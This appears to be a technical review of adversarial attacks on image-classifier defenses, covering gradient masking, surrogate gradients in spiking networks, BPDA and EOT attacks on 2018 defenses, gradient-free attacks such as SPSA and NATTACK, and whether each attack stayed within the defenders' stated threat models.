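JPEG fell to 0.26% after 400 steps. The 34.50% for high-realism CRDR is far above the accuracy that remains after a longer attack, so 19.22% is a much better upper limit. The high setting still leads the low setting by more than 11 points. Its accuracy without an attack is also higher, but that doesn't explain the whole lead, since 31% of its correct answers survive the attack, compared with 17% at the low setting.

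Räber and colleagues give several reasons to think that masking isn't responsible. If CRDR's gradients were useless, a larger budget wouldn't help the attacker much, but 400 steps with a budget of 16/255 reduce high-realism CRDR's accuracy to 1.30%. Hyperprior, whose gradients are useless, loses hardly any accuracy in the same test. This is good evidence that CRDR's gradients carry real information, but it doesn't show that they are accurate enough for small budgets, where adversarial examples are rarer and a rough direction is more likely to miss them.

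The researchers also measured how jagged the loss is around an attacked image. Its standard deviation was 0.3156 for high realism, 0.3343 for low realism and 0.0544 for the classifier alone. Realism therefore doesn't seem to make the gradients worse. But both settings make the loss about six times as jagged as it is for the classifier alone, and the researchers concede that both mask gradients to some degree. The comparison supports their claim that realism helps, but it doesn't show that all of the remaining accuracy is genuine.

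One apparent sign of masking in high-realism CRDR disappears when the attack using the codec's own gradient runs for more steps. With a budget of 16/255, that attack left CRDR at 13.93%, while the U-Net attack left it at 7.98%. Räber and colleagues suggest that unusual inputs had made the true gradient less useful, but the U-Net attack had ten times as many steps. After 100 steps, the attack using the codec's own gradient left CRDR at only 2.54%.

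Other signs of masking are harder to dismiss. An attack using the gradient from another realism setting worked slightly better than one using the codec's own, and the researchers don't report a 400-step version of that attack. When a defense applied JPEG 50 times, an attack with a budget of 8/255 that computed its gradient through all 50 rounds left accuracy at 67.92%, while one that computed it through a single round left accuracy at 7.10%. Repeated CRDR showed a similar effect, which Räber and colleagues take as further evidence of some masking.

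A different attack might still break high-realism CRDR, even though its accuracy had almost stopped falling by 400 steps. Hyperprior's accuracy also held steady under its own gradient, but the U-Net attack broke it. The experiments are fairly strong evidence that adding realism makes a codec harder to attack. They put the robust accuracy of high-realism CRDR somewhere between zero and 19%, but include no repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

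That level isn't competitive in any case. Without a codec, the 11 leading robust classifiers that Räber and colleagues took from RobustBench kept 58% to 71% accuracy under PGD at the same budget. Adding CRDR lowered the accuracy of all 11, with or without an attack.

### Networks that never have a gradient

A defended image classifier usually has only one component that lacks a useful derivative, whereas every unit in a spiking neural network lacks one. Engineers developed these networks to save energy, but some researchers also came to consider them more robust to attacks than ordinary networks.

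A spiking neuron adds up its input over several time steps and sends a signal, called a spike, when the total reaches a threshold. In a common version, part of the stored total leaks away at each step:

$$V(t) = \lambda V(t-1) + I(t)$$

The neuron outputs 1 and resets if *V* reaches the threshold, and otherwise outputs 0. Suppose λ is 0.5, the threshold is 1 and the input is a constant 0.6. *V* goes from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.05, so the neuron spikes at the third step. With an input of 0.61 it also spikes at the third step, so nothing downstream changes. With an input of 0.57, *V* is only 0.9975 at that step, so the neuron doesn't spike. The output is therefore a step function of the input, like the output of a rounding defense.

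To train such a network at all, people run the real spikes forward and use a surrogate gradient backward, which is the same method as BPDA. One popular surrogate is the derivative of a scaled arctangent,

$$g(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1 + \left(\frac{\pi}{2}\alpha u\right)^2\right]}$$

where *u* is the distance from the threshold and α sets how sharply the curve peaks there. An attacker needs a surrogate too, and knowing the whole network doesn't determine which one to use. As *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out, the surrogate has no effect on a finished network's outputs, so an attacker who has only the finished network can't see which one its builders chose.

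In *Attacking the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of surrogate matters. They ran Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with each of seven surrogates in the backward pass and left the forward pass unchanged. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified images on which the attack succeeded, with a perturbation budget of 0.031.

| Network | Images | Weakest surrogate | Strongest surrogate |
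| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Converted from an ordinary network | CIFAR-100 | 46.8 (piecewise exponential) | 99.3 (arctangent) |
| Trained directly with spikes | CIFAR-10 | 17.4 (fast sigmoid) | 94.6 (arctangent) |
| HIRE, a training method meant to add robustness | CIFAR-100 | 26.2 (piecewise exponential) | 95.9 (piecewise linear) |
| Adversarial training with generated images | CIFAR-10 | 34.1 (fast sigmoid) | 56.0 (rectangle) |

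In the second row, the same network resists 83% of attacks or 5%, depending only on a curve that it never uses to classify pictures. The shape of the fast sigmoid may explain its poor result. Under the paper's formula, it gives a neuron one unit from its threshold 40% as much weight as a neuron at the threshold. The arctangent surrogate gives that neuron 9%, so it concentrates on neurons that a small change could switch.

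No surrogate was best everywhere. The piecewise exponential was the strongest on ImageNet at the smallest budget but among the weakest on CIFAR-10. Attacking with the surrogate used in training isn't reliable either. HIRE's own surrogate gave the best attack on its CIFAR-10 network, with 98.5% success, but reached only 68.0% on its CIFAR-100 network. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) describes attacking with the training surrogate as common practice and warns that it can give a false sense of security.

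*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that undefended SEW-ResNets, a spiking version of a standard architecture, resisted attacks about as well as several leading defenses. It attributes this to sparse gradients, whose entries are mostly zero or close to it. But a sparse gradient hinders only attacks that use it, and its sparsity depends partly on the surrogate function used to approximate the gradient. With the arctangent surrogate, attacks by Xu, Mahmood and colleagues succeeded on 92.3% of CIFAR-10 images and 100% of ImageNet images against undefended SEW-ResNets.

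### Better surrogates and longer attacks

Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, computed gradients through each neuron's average firing rate instead of its individual spikes, using a simple curve that relates the rate to the neuron's total input. They did this because they had found that shuffling the order of each neuron's spikes hardly changed accuracy, which fell from 93.06% to 92.21% in one network. The networks were evidently using the number of spikes and not their timing.

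In single-step attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the rate-based gradient raised the success rate from 86.3% to 93.7% on one network and from 84.2% to 92.9% on another. With five PGD steps, both methods succeeded on more than 99% of images. Bu and colleagues also found that, under the rate-based attack, spiking networks were more vulnerable than a comparable ordinary network at every leak setting they tried, although earlier work had suggested that leaky neurons make a network more robust.

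The results for a network that first turns each picture into random spikes look less reliable. The rate-based attack succeeded on 58.0% of images with one step but only 57.1% with five. Athalye and colleagues list a multi-step attack doing worse than a single-step one as a warning sign, so this network is probably weaker than either figure suggests.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, studied why no fixed surrogate works well for every neuron. A sharp surrogate resembles the true step function more closely, but it is nearly zero for neurons far from their thresholds. With α = 2, the arctangent surrogate is 0.98 at a distance of 0.05 and 0.09 at a distance of 1. With α = 20, these become 2.9 and 0.01, so the distant neuron almost drops out of the calculation. The researchers measure this loss as the share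 of the curve's area that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron does, which for the arctangent surrogate is

$$G(\alpha |u|) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\alpha |u|\right)$$

*G* is 0 at the threshold and approaches 1 as the gradient vanishes. Because the curve bends downward, the average of *G* over an attack can't exceed *G* at the average distance. To keep the average loss below a limit *A*, it is therefore enough to choose

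$$\alpha \le \frac{G^{-1}(A)}{\mathbb{E}|u|}$$

For *A* = 0.87, the numerator is about 3.07. A neuron that is on average 0.1 from its threshold can have a sharpness of about 31, while one that is 1 away gets about 3. The attack tracks these distances as it runs and updates every neuron's sharpness separately for each image. Wang and colleagues combined this with a new version of PGD that adapts its step size to each pixel.

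They tested adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. The surrogate from training, combined with Auto-PGD, succeeded on 75.38% of images, and the new combination succeeded on 88.44%. With the new optimizer, the best fixed sharpness they found reached 84.04%, so part of the gain came from adapting the surrogate to each neuron. The gap was largest on a network that used a newer type of unit, the parallel spiking neuron. The older surrogates that worked on it at all succeeded on 43% to 79% of images, and the new attack succeeded on 98.56%.

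The comparison also reversed an earlier ranking. With Auto-PGD, the rate-based attack succeeded on 63.94% of images, a lower rate than that of the training surrogate it was supposed to improve on. Wang and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies used too few steps, which favored methods that make fast early progress. That is plausible, but Bu and colleagues drew their main results from networks without adversarial training, so the number of steps wasn't the only difference between the studies.

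Even the new attack doesn't give a final measurement, because its success rate was still rising slightly after 1,000 steps and an older surrogate narrowly beat it on a network with random spike inputs. A sensible precaution is to try several surrogates on each image and count the image as broken if any of them works. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* does this, but its main PGD attacks run for only ten steps per surrogate.

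## Whether the attacks kept to what the defenses had claimed

Most of the evidence against non-differentiable defenses comes from attacks that researchers designed after reading the defenders' papers. What an attack refuted depends on what the defenders had claimed. Athalye and colleagues write that they tested each defense under the threat model in which its designers called it secure, because an attack outside that threat model would be easier but prove less. This is accurate for most of the defenses they attacked with BPDA. The hardest case is that of Guo and colleagues, who measured robustness against an attacker unaware of the defense but also argued that their defense would hinder an attacker who knew about it.

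### Nine papers from ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined papers accepted in 2018 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. This excluded two papers with proofs and the one on ensemble adversarial training, which argued only for black-box security. They judged that seven of the remaining nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and reported defeating six of those completely and one partially. The table gives the accuracy left after their attacks. Where a defense's designers had suggested combining it with adversarial training, the figure is for the defense alone.

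| Defense | Images | Budget | Attack | Accuracy left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | BPDA | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues' transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (root mean square) | BPDA, or EOT for cropping | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST digits | 0.14 (root mean square) | BPDA | 55% |
| Random resizing | ImageNet | 0.031 | EOT | 0% |
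| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | high-confidence adversarial examples | 5% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | ordinary gradient attack | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | ordinary gradient attack | 15% |

Only four of the seven successful attacks used BPDA, so the study would have been damaging even if approximate gradients had been banned. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off neurons, was originally tested with only a single gradient step, and EOT was enough to defeat it.

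The seven also include a paper that didn't propose a defense. Ma and colleagues measured how an image's distances to its nearest neighbours are distributed, and used this to tell adversarial examples from ordinary images. They told Athalye and colleagues that they didn't intend the method as a defense, although they had argued that it was hard to evade. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and looked for images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of these as harmless, compared with 98% of unmodified images. The attack refuted the argument that the method was hard to evade, but counting the paper as a broken defense overstates what Ma and colleagues had claimed.

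### Thermometer encoding

*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) claimed that its encoding significantly increases a network's robustness. Buckman, Roy and colleagues built their own white-box attack for discrete inputs, called LS-PGA, and trained networks to resist it. The abstract reports that accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, rose from 93.20% to 94.30% under the "strongest known white-box attack".

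BPDA is another white-box attack, and Athalye and colleagues kept to a budget of 0.031, so their attack stayed within the conditions the defense claimed to withstand. They first reproduced the defenders' result for an adversarially trained network with the encoding, which kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under LS-PGA. BPDA then reduced that network's accuracy to well below the 47% they measured for adversarial training without the encoding. For a network with the encoding but no adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 0%.

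Buckman and colleagues could point to the word "known", since a later attack can't change a network's accuracy under the best attack available when they wrote. But they also wrote that networks with the encoding consistently have higher accuracy on adversarial examples. Under BPDA, adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 were less accurate with the encoding than without it. Athalye and colleagues did not attack the MNIST results, because when a paper covered MNIST and another dataset, they tested only the larger one.

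### PixelDefend

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) considered only white-box attacks, which it defined as attacks with access to the classifier's weights. That definition doesn't mention the purifier, the part of the defense that cleans the picture before classification. The purifier changes the picture one colour value at a time. From the values within 16 of the original on the 0-to-255 scale, it picks the most probable one according to a generative model.

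In the main experiments, the attacker targeted only the classifier, and the researchers then purified the attacked images. The most damaging of these attacks left an ordinary network with 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. If the claim covered only attacks of this kind, an attack on the purifier would fall outside it.

But Song and colleagues went further and argued that adversarial examples for the purifier and classifier together are hard to find. They had written out the purification as one very deep differentiable network and run an iterative attack through it. The gradients vanished, and the attack returned the original images unchanged. The attack took about 10 hours for 100 images. They added that gradient methods are bad at finding probable images. A standard optimizer, started from random points near an image, usually made the image less probable.

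Unlike these observations, one argument from Song and colleagues doesn't depend on the attacker's gradient. They trained the generative model and the classifier separately, so the changes that make an image more probable should have little in common with those that make the classifier wrong. Few images should therefore survive purification and still fool the classifier.

Athalye and colleagues tested that argument with BPDA, which avoids the purifier's gradient. They used the identity function in the backward pass, which is a reasonable approximation because the purifier can't change any value by more than 16. Accuracy fell to 9%, so images that still fool the classifier after purification are common. The attack isn't especially slow. Song and colleagues' purifier handles 3.6 images per second, so purification takes less than five minutes for 1,000 attack steps on one image, while their own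 failed attack took six minutes per image.

The attack that left 9% accuracy refutes the claim that end-to-end adversarial examples are hard to find. Song and colleagues had also invited people to attack the defense, so they can hardly have considered such an attack off limits. The 46% is still correct for attackers who ignore the purifier, but the 9% comes from a different kind of attack, so the two shouldn't be read as before-and-after figures.

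The higher figure of 70% in the PixelDefend abstract comes from a different system, which used a classifier trained on single-step adversarial examples and adjusted how strongly it purified each image. Athalye and colleagues don't report attacking that system. But they combined PixelDefend with the stronger adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and found no gain over the training alone, so the system's accuracy would probably fall below 70% under BPDA.

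### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, allowed the attacker more knowledge than any other paper here. Their white-box attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and the defense and can compute gradients through both. In a stricter version, the attacker also knows the random seed, and therefore every starting point the defense will use to search for the closest generated image. Athalye and colleagues don't normally assume the attacker knows that much. Defense-GAN's rules clearly permitted the BPDA attack.

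Defense-GAN runs 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points. Samangouei and colleagues argued that this search makes the defense resistant to gradient attacks, because the attacker must carry a gradient back through every step. Their results contain a sign that the defense had only hidden adversarial examples. The table shows the MNIST accuracy of four classifiers with Defense-GAN under a single-step attack that may change each pixel by up to 0.3. The black-box attacker made the images using a separate network trained to copy the classifier's outputs.

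| Classifier | No attack | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 99.7 | 91.4 | 98.8 |
| B | 96.2 | 88.4 | 95.6 |
| C | 99.6 | 92.2 | 98.9 |
| D | 99.2 | 91.6 | 98.0 |

The black-box attack did more damage than the white-box attack on every classifier. Athalye and colleagues treat this as a warning sign, and it means the white-box figures overstate the true robustness.

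Samangouei and colleagues also reported that a longer search made the defense more robust to white-box attacks. With 25 steps instead of 200, classifier A kept only 94.7% accuracy. But a longer search also makes the attacker's gradient less useful. Under black-box attacks, which don't need that gradient, accuracy began to fall once the search passed a certain length, which they explained by saying that a long search reproduces some of the adversarial noise along with the digit.

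Defense-GAN's design assumes that adversarial images lie further from its generator's pictures than ordinary images do. Athalye and colleagues refuted this assumption with a reparameterized attack, which works only if the defense's search is perfect. Against the real defense they needed BPDA, which succeeded only 45% of the time, leaving 55% accuracy. This contradicts the defenders' white-box figures of 92% to 99%, but it is a much weaker result than the one for thermometer encoding, where accuracy fell to 0%.

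Samangouei and colleagues set no limit on the size of the change in their strongest white-box attack, so Athalye and colleagues had to choose one. Their summary lists a Euclidean budget of 0.005 for both Defense-GAN and Guo and colleagues' transformations, but the two numbers are on different scales. For Defense-GAN, tested on MNIST, they divided the total Euclidean distance by the number of pixels, 784, so a figure of 0.0051 means a distance of 4.0, or a root-mean-square change of 0.14 per pixel. That is about half of the 0.3 that the single-step attack could apply to every pixel, although BPDA may have changed some pixels by more than 0.3.

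### White-box attackers who don't know about the defense

Later in 2018, two more defenses appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, by Prakash, Moran and colleagues, presents a defense that replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then removes the noise this creates. Prakash and colleagues say they consider white-box attacks, and they list non-differentiability as one of the defense's two main properties. The other defense, by Liao and colleagues, cleans the image with a neural network that is fully differentiable and not random.

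In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini reduced both defenses to 0% accuracy on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, smaller than the original papers used. They used BPDA for the pixel replacement and made the classifier output a label chosen in advance 97% of the time, counting only images that received that label in at least nine runs out of ten. Against Liao and colleagues' defense, ordinary PGD succeeded on every image.

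The attack on the differentiable defense most clearly went beyond what the defenders had claimed. Liao and colleagues had written that, under an established definition, their "white-box" attacks should be called oblivious, meaning that the attacker doesn't know about the defense. Athalye and Carlini quote this statement but tested a stronger attacker anyway. They consider security against oblivious attackers useless because a serious attacker would consider that a defense might exist, and they point out that many earlier defenses had already provided that security. They also note that even a black-box attacker may know that a defense exists.

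These are good reasons to ask for a stronger claim, but Liao and colleagues made only the weaker one. The attack shows that the defense fails against an informed attacker, but their measurements could still be correct.

The case of Pixel Deflection is less clear, because Prakash and colleagues called their attacks white-box but described most of them as using the gradient of the classification model. If "white-box" has its usual meaning, BPDA was within the claim, but if the attacker was supposed to know only the classifier, BPDA went further than the original experiments. Either way, the defense's non-differentiability did not protect it against an attacker who knew about the pixel replacement.

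### What Guo and colleagues tested

Guo and colleagues never tested an attacker better informed than their gray-box one, who has the network's weights but is unaware of the defense.

In the first experiment, they built adversarial images for an ordinary ResNet-50 and transformed the images before classifying them. Total variation minimization and quilting raised accuracy to 30–40%, and averaging over 30 random crops raised it to 40–60%. The same network classifies about 76% of unaltered images correctly.

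The defenders then retrained the network on transformed images, while the attacker still used the original network. They called this a black-box test because the attacker had the wrong weights. Quilting withstood 80% to 90% of the attacks. Combining several transformations with a different network architecture gave about 71% accuracy under all four attack methods, compared with 75% on unaltered images.

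Finally, they gave the attacker the retrained networks but still withheld the transformation. Networks using the better defenses classified up to half of the adversarial images correctly, while JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels did badly. This test shows that retraining alone doesn't account for the robustness, but it doesn't cover an attacker who can run the transformation.

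Guo and colleagues were open about this limit, and listed attacks designed specifically for their transformations as future work.

### What Guo and colleagues argued

Their case for the transformations goes well beyond these experiments. One of the three aims in their introduction is a defense that still works when the attacker "has information on the defense strategy being used". They also describe an ideal transformation as one that hinders even an attacker who knows it.

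They also appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle when they criticize earlier defenses for assuming too much about the attack. An attacker can get around such defenses by changing methods. By that standard, a test is also inadequate if it assumes the attacker doesn't know about the defense.

In the abstract, Guo and colleagues attribute the strength of the best defenses to their being non-differentiable and random. This is a prediction about better-informed attackers, since none of the attackers in the experiments was trying to get around a transformation. They also use the term "the white-box setting" loosely at one point, calling three of the defenses "fairly robust" in it after describing a test in which the attacker has the retrained networks but not the transformation.

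These passages gave Athalye and colleagues reasonable grounds for including the paper among those that argue for white-box robustness, but their summary of it is less accurate. They write that Guo and colleagues didn't succeed in white-box attacks and attributed this to the attacker not having the random numbers drawn at test time. Guo and colleagues report no attack on the full system by someone who knew the transformation. They called randomness "particularly crucial" based on their gray-box results, and didn't discuss what would happen if an attacker learned the random draws.

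### What the attack on the transformations showed

Athalye and colleagues replaced colour reduction, JPEG compression, total variation minimization and quilting with the identity function when computing gradients. Cropping is differentiable, so they only had to average over random crops. They attacked an Inception-v3 network, after confirming that it gave similar results to the ResNet-50 in the original paper. Under attacks that ignored the transformations, the strongest defenses had kept more than 60% accuracy at the smallest budget. BPDA reduced the strongest defense's accuracy to 0% at that budget.

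Whether the attack stayed within the original limits on distance takes some working out, because Athalye and colleagues give two different figures. Guo and colleagues divide the size of the change by the size of the image, and both have the same number of entries, so

$$\frac{\|x-x'\|_2}{\|x\|_2} = \frac{\mathrm{RMS}(x-x')}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}$$

where RMS is the root mean square of the pixel values. The smallest budget is a ratio of 0.01. Athalye and colleagues' text equates this with a root-mean-square change of 0.05, but pixel values never exceed 1, so the change can't exceed 0.01. Their summary table gives 0.005, which is right for an image whose root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5. On the 0-to-255 scale, that is a typical change of only 1.3. Guo and colleagues used a ratio of 0.06 for their comparison with ensemble adversarial training, six times the attackers' budget.

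The attack also had a harder goal than the original paper required. Guo and colleagues counted any change of label as a success, whereas Athalye and colleagues tried to force a specific, randomly selected label on ImageNet. The attack was therefore well within the original threat model in distance and goal, and the only dispute is over what the attacker knew.

The attack disproves the prediction that a random, non-differentiable transformation would stop an informed attacker. It does not test the abstract's claim that the defense eliminates 60% of gray-box and 90% of black-box attacks, because that claim concerns attackers who are unaware of the transformation.

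Athalye and colleagues record one response to their quilting attack in a footnote that cites personal communication with the defenders. The response is that the defense may be stronger if the attacker doesn't have complete information about the exact quilting process. Such an attacker might know that the images are quilted but lack, for example, the database of a million patches. This attacker would know more than the one in Guo and colleagues' experiments and less than the one using BPDA, and neither paper tests this case. The defenders took their patches from ImageNet's training images, so an attacker could build a similar database from the same collection, though adversarial examples made with it might not work on the original.

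### Refuted and untested claims

The accuracy figures in the table come from the defenders' tests and the later attacks. For PixelDefend and the defense by Guo and colleagues, the earlier figure measures accuracy against an attacker who ignored the defense. The last column lists results that these attacks did not address.

| Defense | Attacker the designers described | Accuracy before and after | Claim refuted | Not tested |
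| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | white-box | 50% to 0%; 80% to below 47% with adversarial training | the encoding makes networks more robust | results on MNIST |
| PixelDefend | has the classifier's weights | 46% to 9% | adversarial examples for the whole system are hard to find | the system with 70% accuracy |
| Defense-GAN | knows everything, even the random seed | 92–99% to 55% | the long search stops informed attackers | results on clothing images |
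| Pixel Deflection | white-box, with the emphasis on the classifier's gradient | reduced to 0% | the defense resists white-box attackers, in the usual sense | attackers unaware of the defense |
| Liao and colleagues' denoiser | unaware of the defense | reduced to 0% | none within the stated threat model | attackers unaware of the defense |
| Guo and colleagues' transformations | unaware in the experiments, informed in the argument | over 60% to 0% | the transformations hinder informed attackers | unaware or partly informed attackers |

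Some of the untested results deserve more confidence than others. Guo and colleagues' figures for unaware attackers have some independent support, since Athalye and colleagues found similar accuracy with a different network before they used BPDA. The 70% reported for PixelDefend has no such support, and the defense's failure to improve on Mądry and colleagues' training counts against it. No one has measured how well quilting works with a hidden patch database, so the defenders' suggestion that it would be stronger remains a hypothesis.

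## Whether adversarial examples can be found without the gradient

Defenders who object to approximated gradients could ask for a test with gradient-free attacks. These attacks need no approximation of the defense because they run the complete system unchanged and use only the scores it returns. They should still find adversarial examples if the non-differentiable step only hides them, but not if it removes them.

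### Estimating a direction from outputs

An attacker can learn which way to move an image by changing it at random and watching the score, as Tramèr and colleagues did against k-winners-take-all. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, had already used a method of this kind from 1992, called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). At each step, the attacker draws *n* random patterns *v*ᵢ, in which every entry is +1 or −1, and computes

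$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{J(x+\delta v_i) - J(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\, v_i$$

*J* is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the classifier is wrong when *J* is negative. The attacker moves the image in the direction that lowers *J*, then brings it back within the perturbation limit.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the image is (0.66, 0.40) and the defense rounds each pixel to the nearest quarter. With δ = 0.05, the pattern (1, −1) compares a score of 0.50 at (0.71, 0.35) with a score of 0 at (0.61, 0.45), which contributes (5, −5). The pattern (−1, 1) contributes the same, and the other two patterns contribute nothing because the score is 0.25 on both sides. The average is (2.5, −2.5), so the attacker lowers the first pixel and raises the second, as in the successful straight-through attack. If the defense also inverts the picture,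 the straight-through attack goes the wrong way, but this estimate doesn't change because it depends only on the final score. The random changes do have to be large enough to move a pixel across a rounding boundary. With δ = 0.01, no pixel crosses one and the estimate is zero.

Real images need many more patterns because each pattern mixes the effects of thousands of pixel values. Uesato and colleagues measured this on an undefended ImageNet classifier with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and up to 300 steps. SPSA reduced accuracy to 29% with 256 patterns per step and to 0% with 8,192. The remaining 29% was due only to the weakness of the attack, so a defense that survives a small gradient-free attack may have no robustness.

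### JPEG and PixelDefend

Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 patterns and up to 100 steps in their main tests. The formula gives a maximum of 1.6 million runs of the system per image, but many attacks finished within ten steps. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Defense | Images | Budget | Comparison attack | SPSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG | ImageNet | 2/255 | 15 (PGD on the undefended classifier) | 0 |
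| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75 (single step on the undefended classifier) | 10 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 47 (PGD) | 51 |

Against JPEG compression, the attack found an adversarial example for every image it was tried on, without using any derivative of the codec. Uesato and colleagues chose JPEG as a simple example and didn't attack quilting or total variation minimization, the transformations that Guo and colleagues preferred.

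The 10% accuracy for PixelDefend is close to the 9% it had under BPDA. The comparison is only approximate because Uesato and colleagues could test only 100 images and used a faster purifier that improves the image by gradient descent. But an attacker who didn't know about BPDA could evidently have broken PixelDefend too.

Adversarial training serves as a control. Against an adversarially trained network, SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for another such network, which had 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA. When a network's gradients are useful, the two attacks give similar results, and PGD is slightly stronger.

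### NATTACK

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, tested a single gradient-free attack on 13 defenses, including many of those that Athalye and colleagues had broken with separate attacks. NATTACK searches for a region in which most images are adversarial. The attacker keeps a central point μ, draws *b* random vectors εᵢ, converts each μ + σεᵢ into a valid image within the budget, and runs the defended classifier on it. The update is

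$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t - \frac{\eta}{b\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \hat{f}_i\, \varepsilon_i$$

Here *f̂*ᵢ is the loss for draw *i*, rescaled so that the losses in each batch have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The loss is low when the classifier is wrong or nearly wrong, so the center moves towards the draws with the lowest loss. For ImageNet, μ describes a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which the attacker enlarges. The attacker therefore searches over 3,072 numbers instead of the 268,203 in a full picture for the Inception-v3 network.

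The default settings allow 600 steps of 300 draws, or 180,000 runs per image, and Li and colleagues adjusted the settings for images that were harder to attack. The table shows each attack's success rate on correctly classified images. ZOO and QL are older gradient-free attacks. ZOO works on individual pixel values, while QL estimates a gradient from random changes to the whole image, much like SPSA.

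| Defense | BPDA or another gradient attack | ZOO | QL | NATTACK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | 100.0 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 42.3 | 91.2 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 100.0 | 5.9 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| Random resizing | 100.0 | 6.7 | 45.9 | 96.5 |
| Guo and colleagues' transformations | 100.0 | 38.3 | 66.5 | 100.0 |
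| Pixel Deflection | 97.0 | not reported | 8.5 | 100.0 |
| Adversarial training | 46.9 | 16.9 | 40.3 | 47.9 |

NATTACK almost completely broke the defenses with missing or random gradients, but it succeeded on fewer than half of the images when the defense was adversarial training alone. The adversarially trained thermometer network kept about 21% accuracy under BPDA and 8% under NATTACK (converted from success rates), compared with 45% for adversarial training without the encoding. BPDA had therefore overestimated the thermometer network's robustness.

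The result for Guo and colleagues' defense is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues don't specify which of its transformations they attacked. They also list a budget of 0.05, the same figure that appears by mistake in Athalye and colleagues' text, so it isn't clear how large the changes were.

Gradient-free attacks can also fail badly. Testing thermometer encoding only with ZOO would have shown perfect robustness, probably because a small change to one pixel value rarely changes that pixel's encoding. QL did poorly on the adversarially trained version, and Li and colleagues traced this to details of the search. Keeping every trial image within the budget raised QL's success rate from 42.3% to 54.7%, changing the variables it searches over raised it to 83.3%, and rescaling the losses raised it to 90.9%.

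These attacks don't need the classifier's weights, so they can work against a remote service that returns scores. If the service returns only labels, the attacker needs a different method. One such attack succeeded on 66 of 100 images against Guo and colleagues' transformations. A service could also block anyone who submits thousands of similar pictures. That would protect the classifier, but the protection would come from the query limit and the secret weights, and would work equally well for a differentiable classifier. An attacker with a private copy has no query limit, so working without the gradient only makes the attack slower. Against random resizing, NATTACK took an average of 71 seconds per successful image and BPDA took 3.5.

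### Examples made on another network

Transfer attacks don't need the defended system's gradient either, because the attacker builds the images on another network. The thermometer encoding paper included one before anyone had tried BPDA on the encoding. As Athalye and colleagues point out, adversarial examples from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the adversarially trained thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, LS-PGA, reduced it only to 80%. LS-PGA had therefore missed existing adversarial examples for at least 13% of the test images.

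A failed transfer attack is much weaker evidence of robustness. In Uesato and colleagues' replication, Liao and colleagues' denoiser kept 75% accuracy on adversarial images built for the undefended classifier, but 0% when they ran PGD through the whole system. More steps might not have helped the transfer attack, because it was optimizing the images for the wrong system. Li and colleagues found that most adversarial examples for one defended network don't fool another. Transfer between the adversarially trained thermometer network and the other defenses was especially poor in both directions, so the 67% is probably far above that network's true robustness, as NATTACK's 8% also suggests.

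### Exact answers for binarized networks

For some networks, a solver can prove that an image has no adversarial example. Binarized neural networks restrict their weights and internal signals to two values to save computation, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. Their simplicity also makes them suitable for exact analysis. Each neuron counts how many of its inputs have the right value and switches on if the count reaches a threshold:

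$$y = 1 \iff \sum_{j} l_j \ge b$$

where *l*ⱼ is an input or its opposite, depending on the sign of the weight. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) translated a whole network into logical conditions of this kind. Adding the conditions that the image stays within the budget and that some wrong class gets the highest score turns the search for an adversarial example into a satisfiability problem. A solver then either returns an adversarial example or proves that there isn't one.

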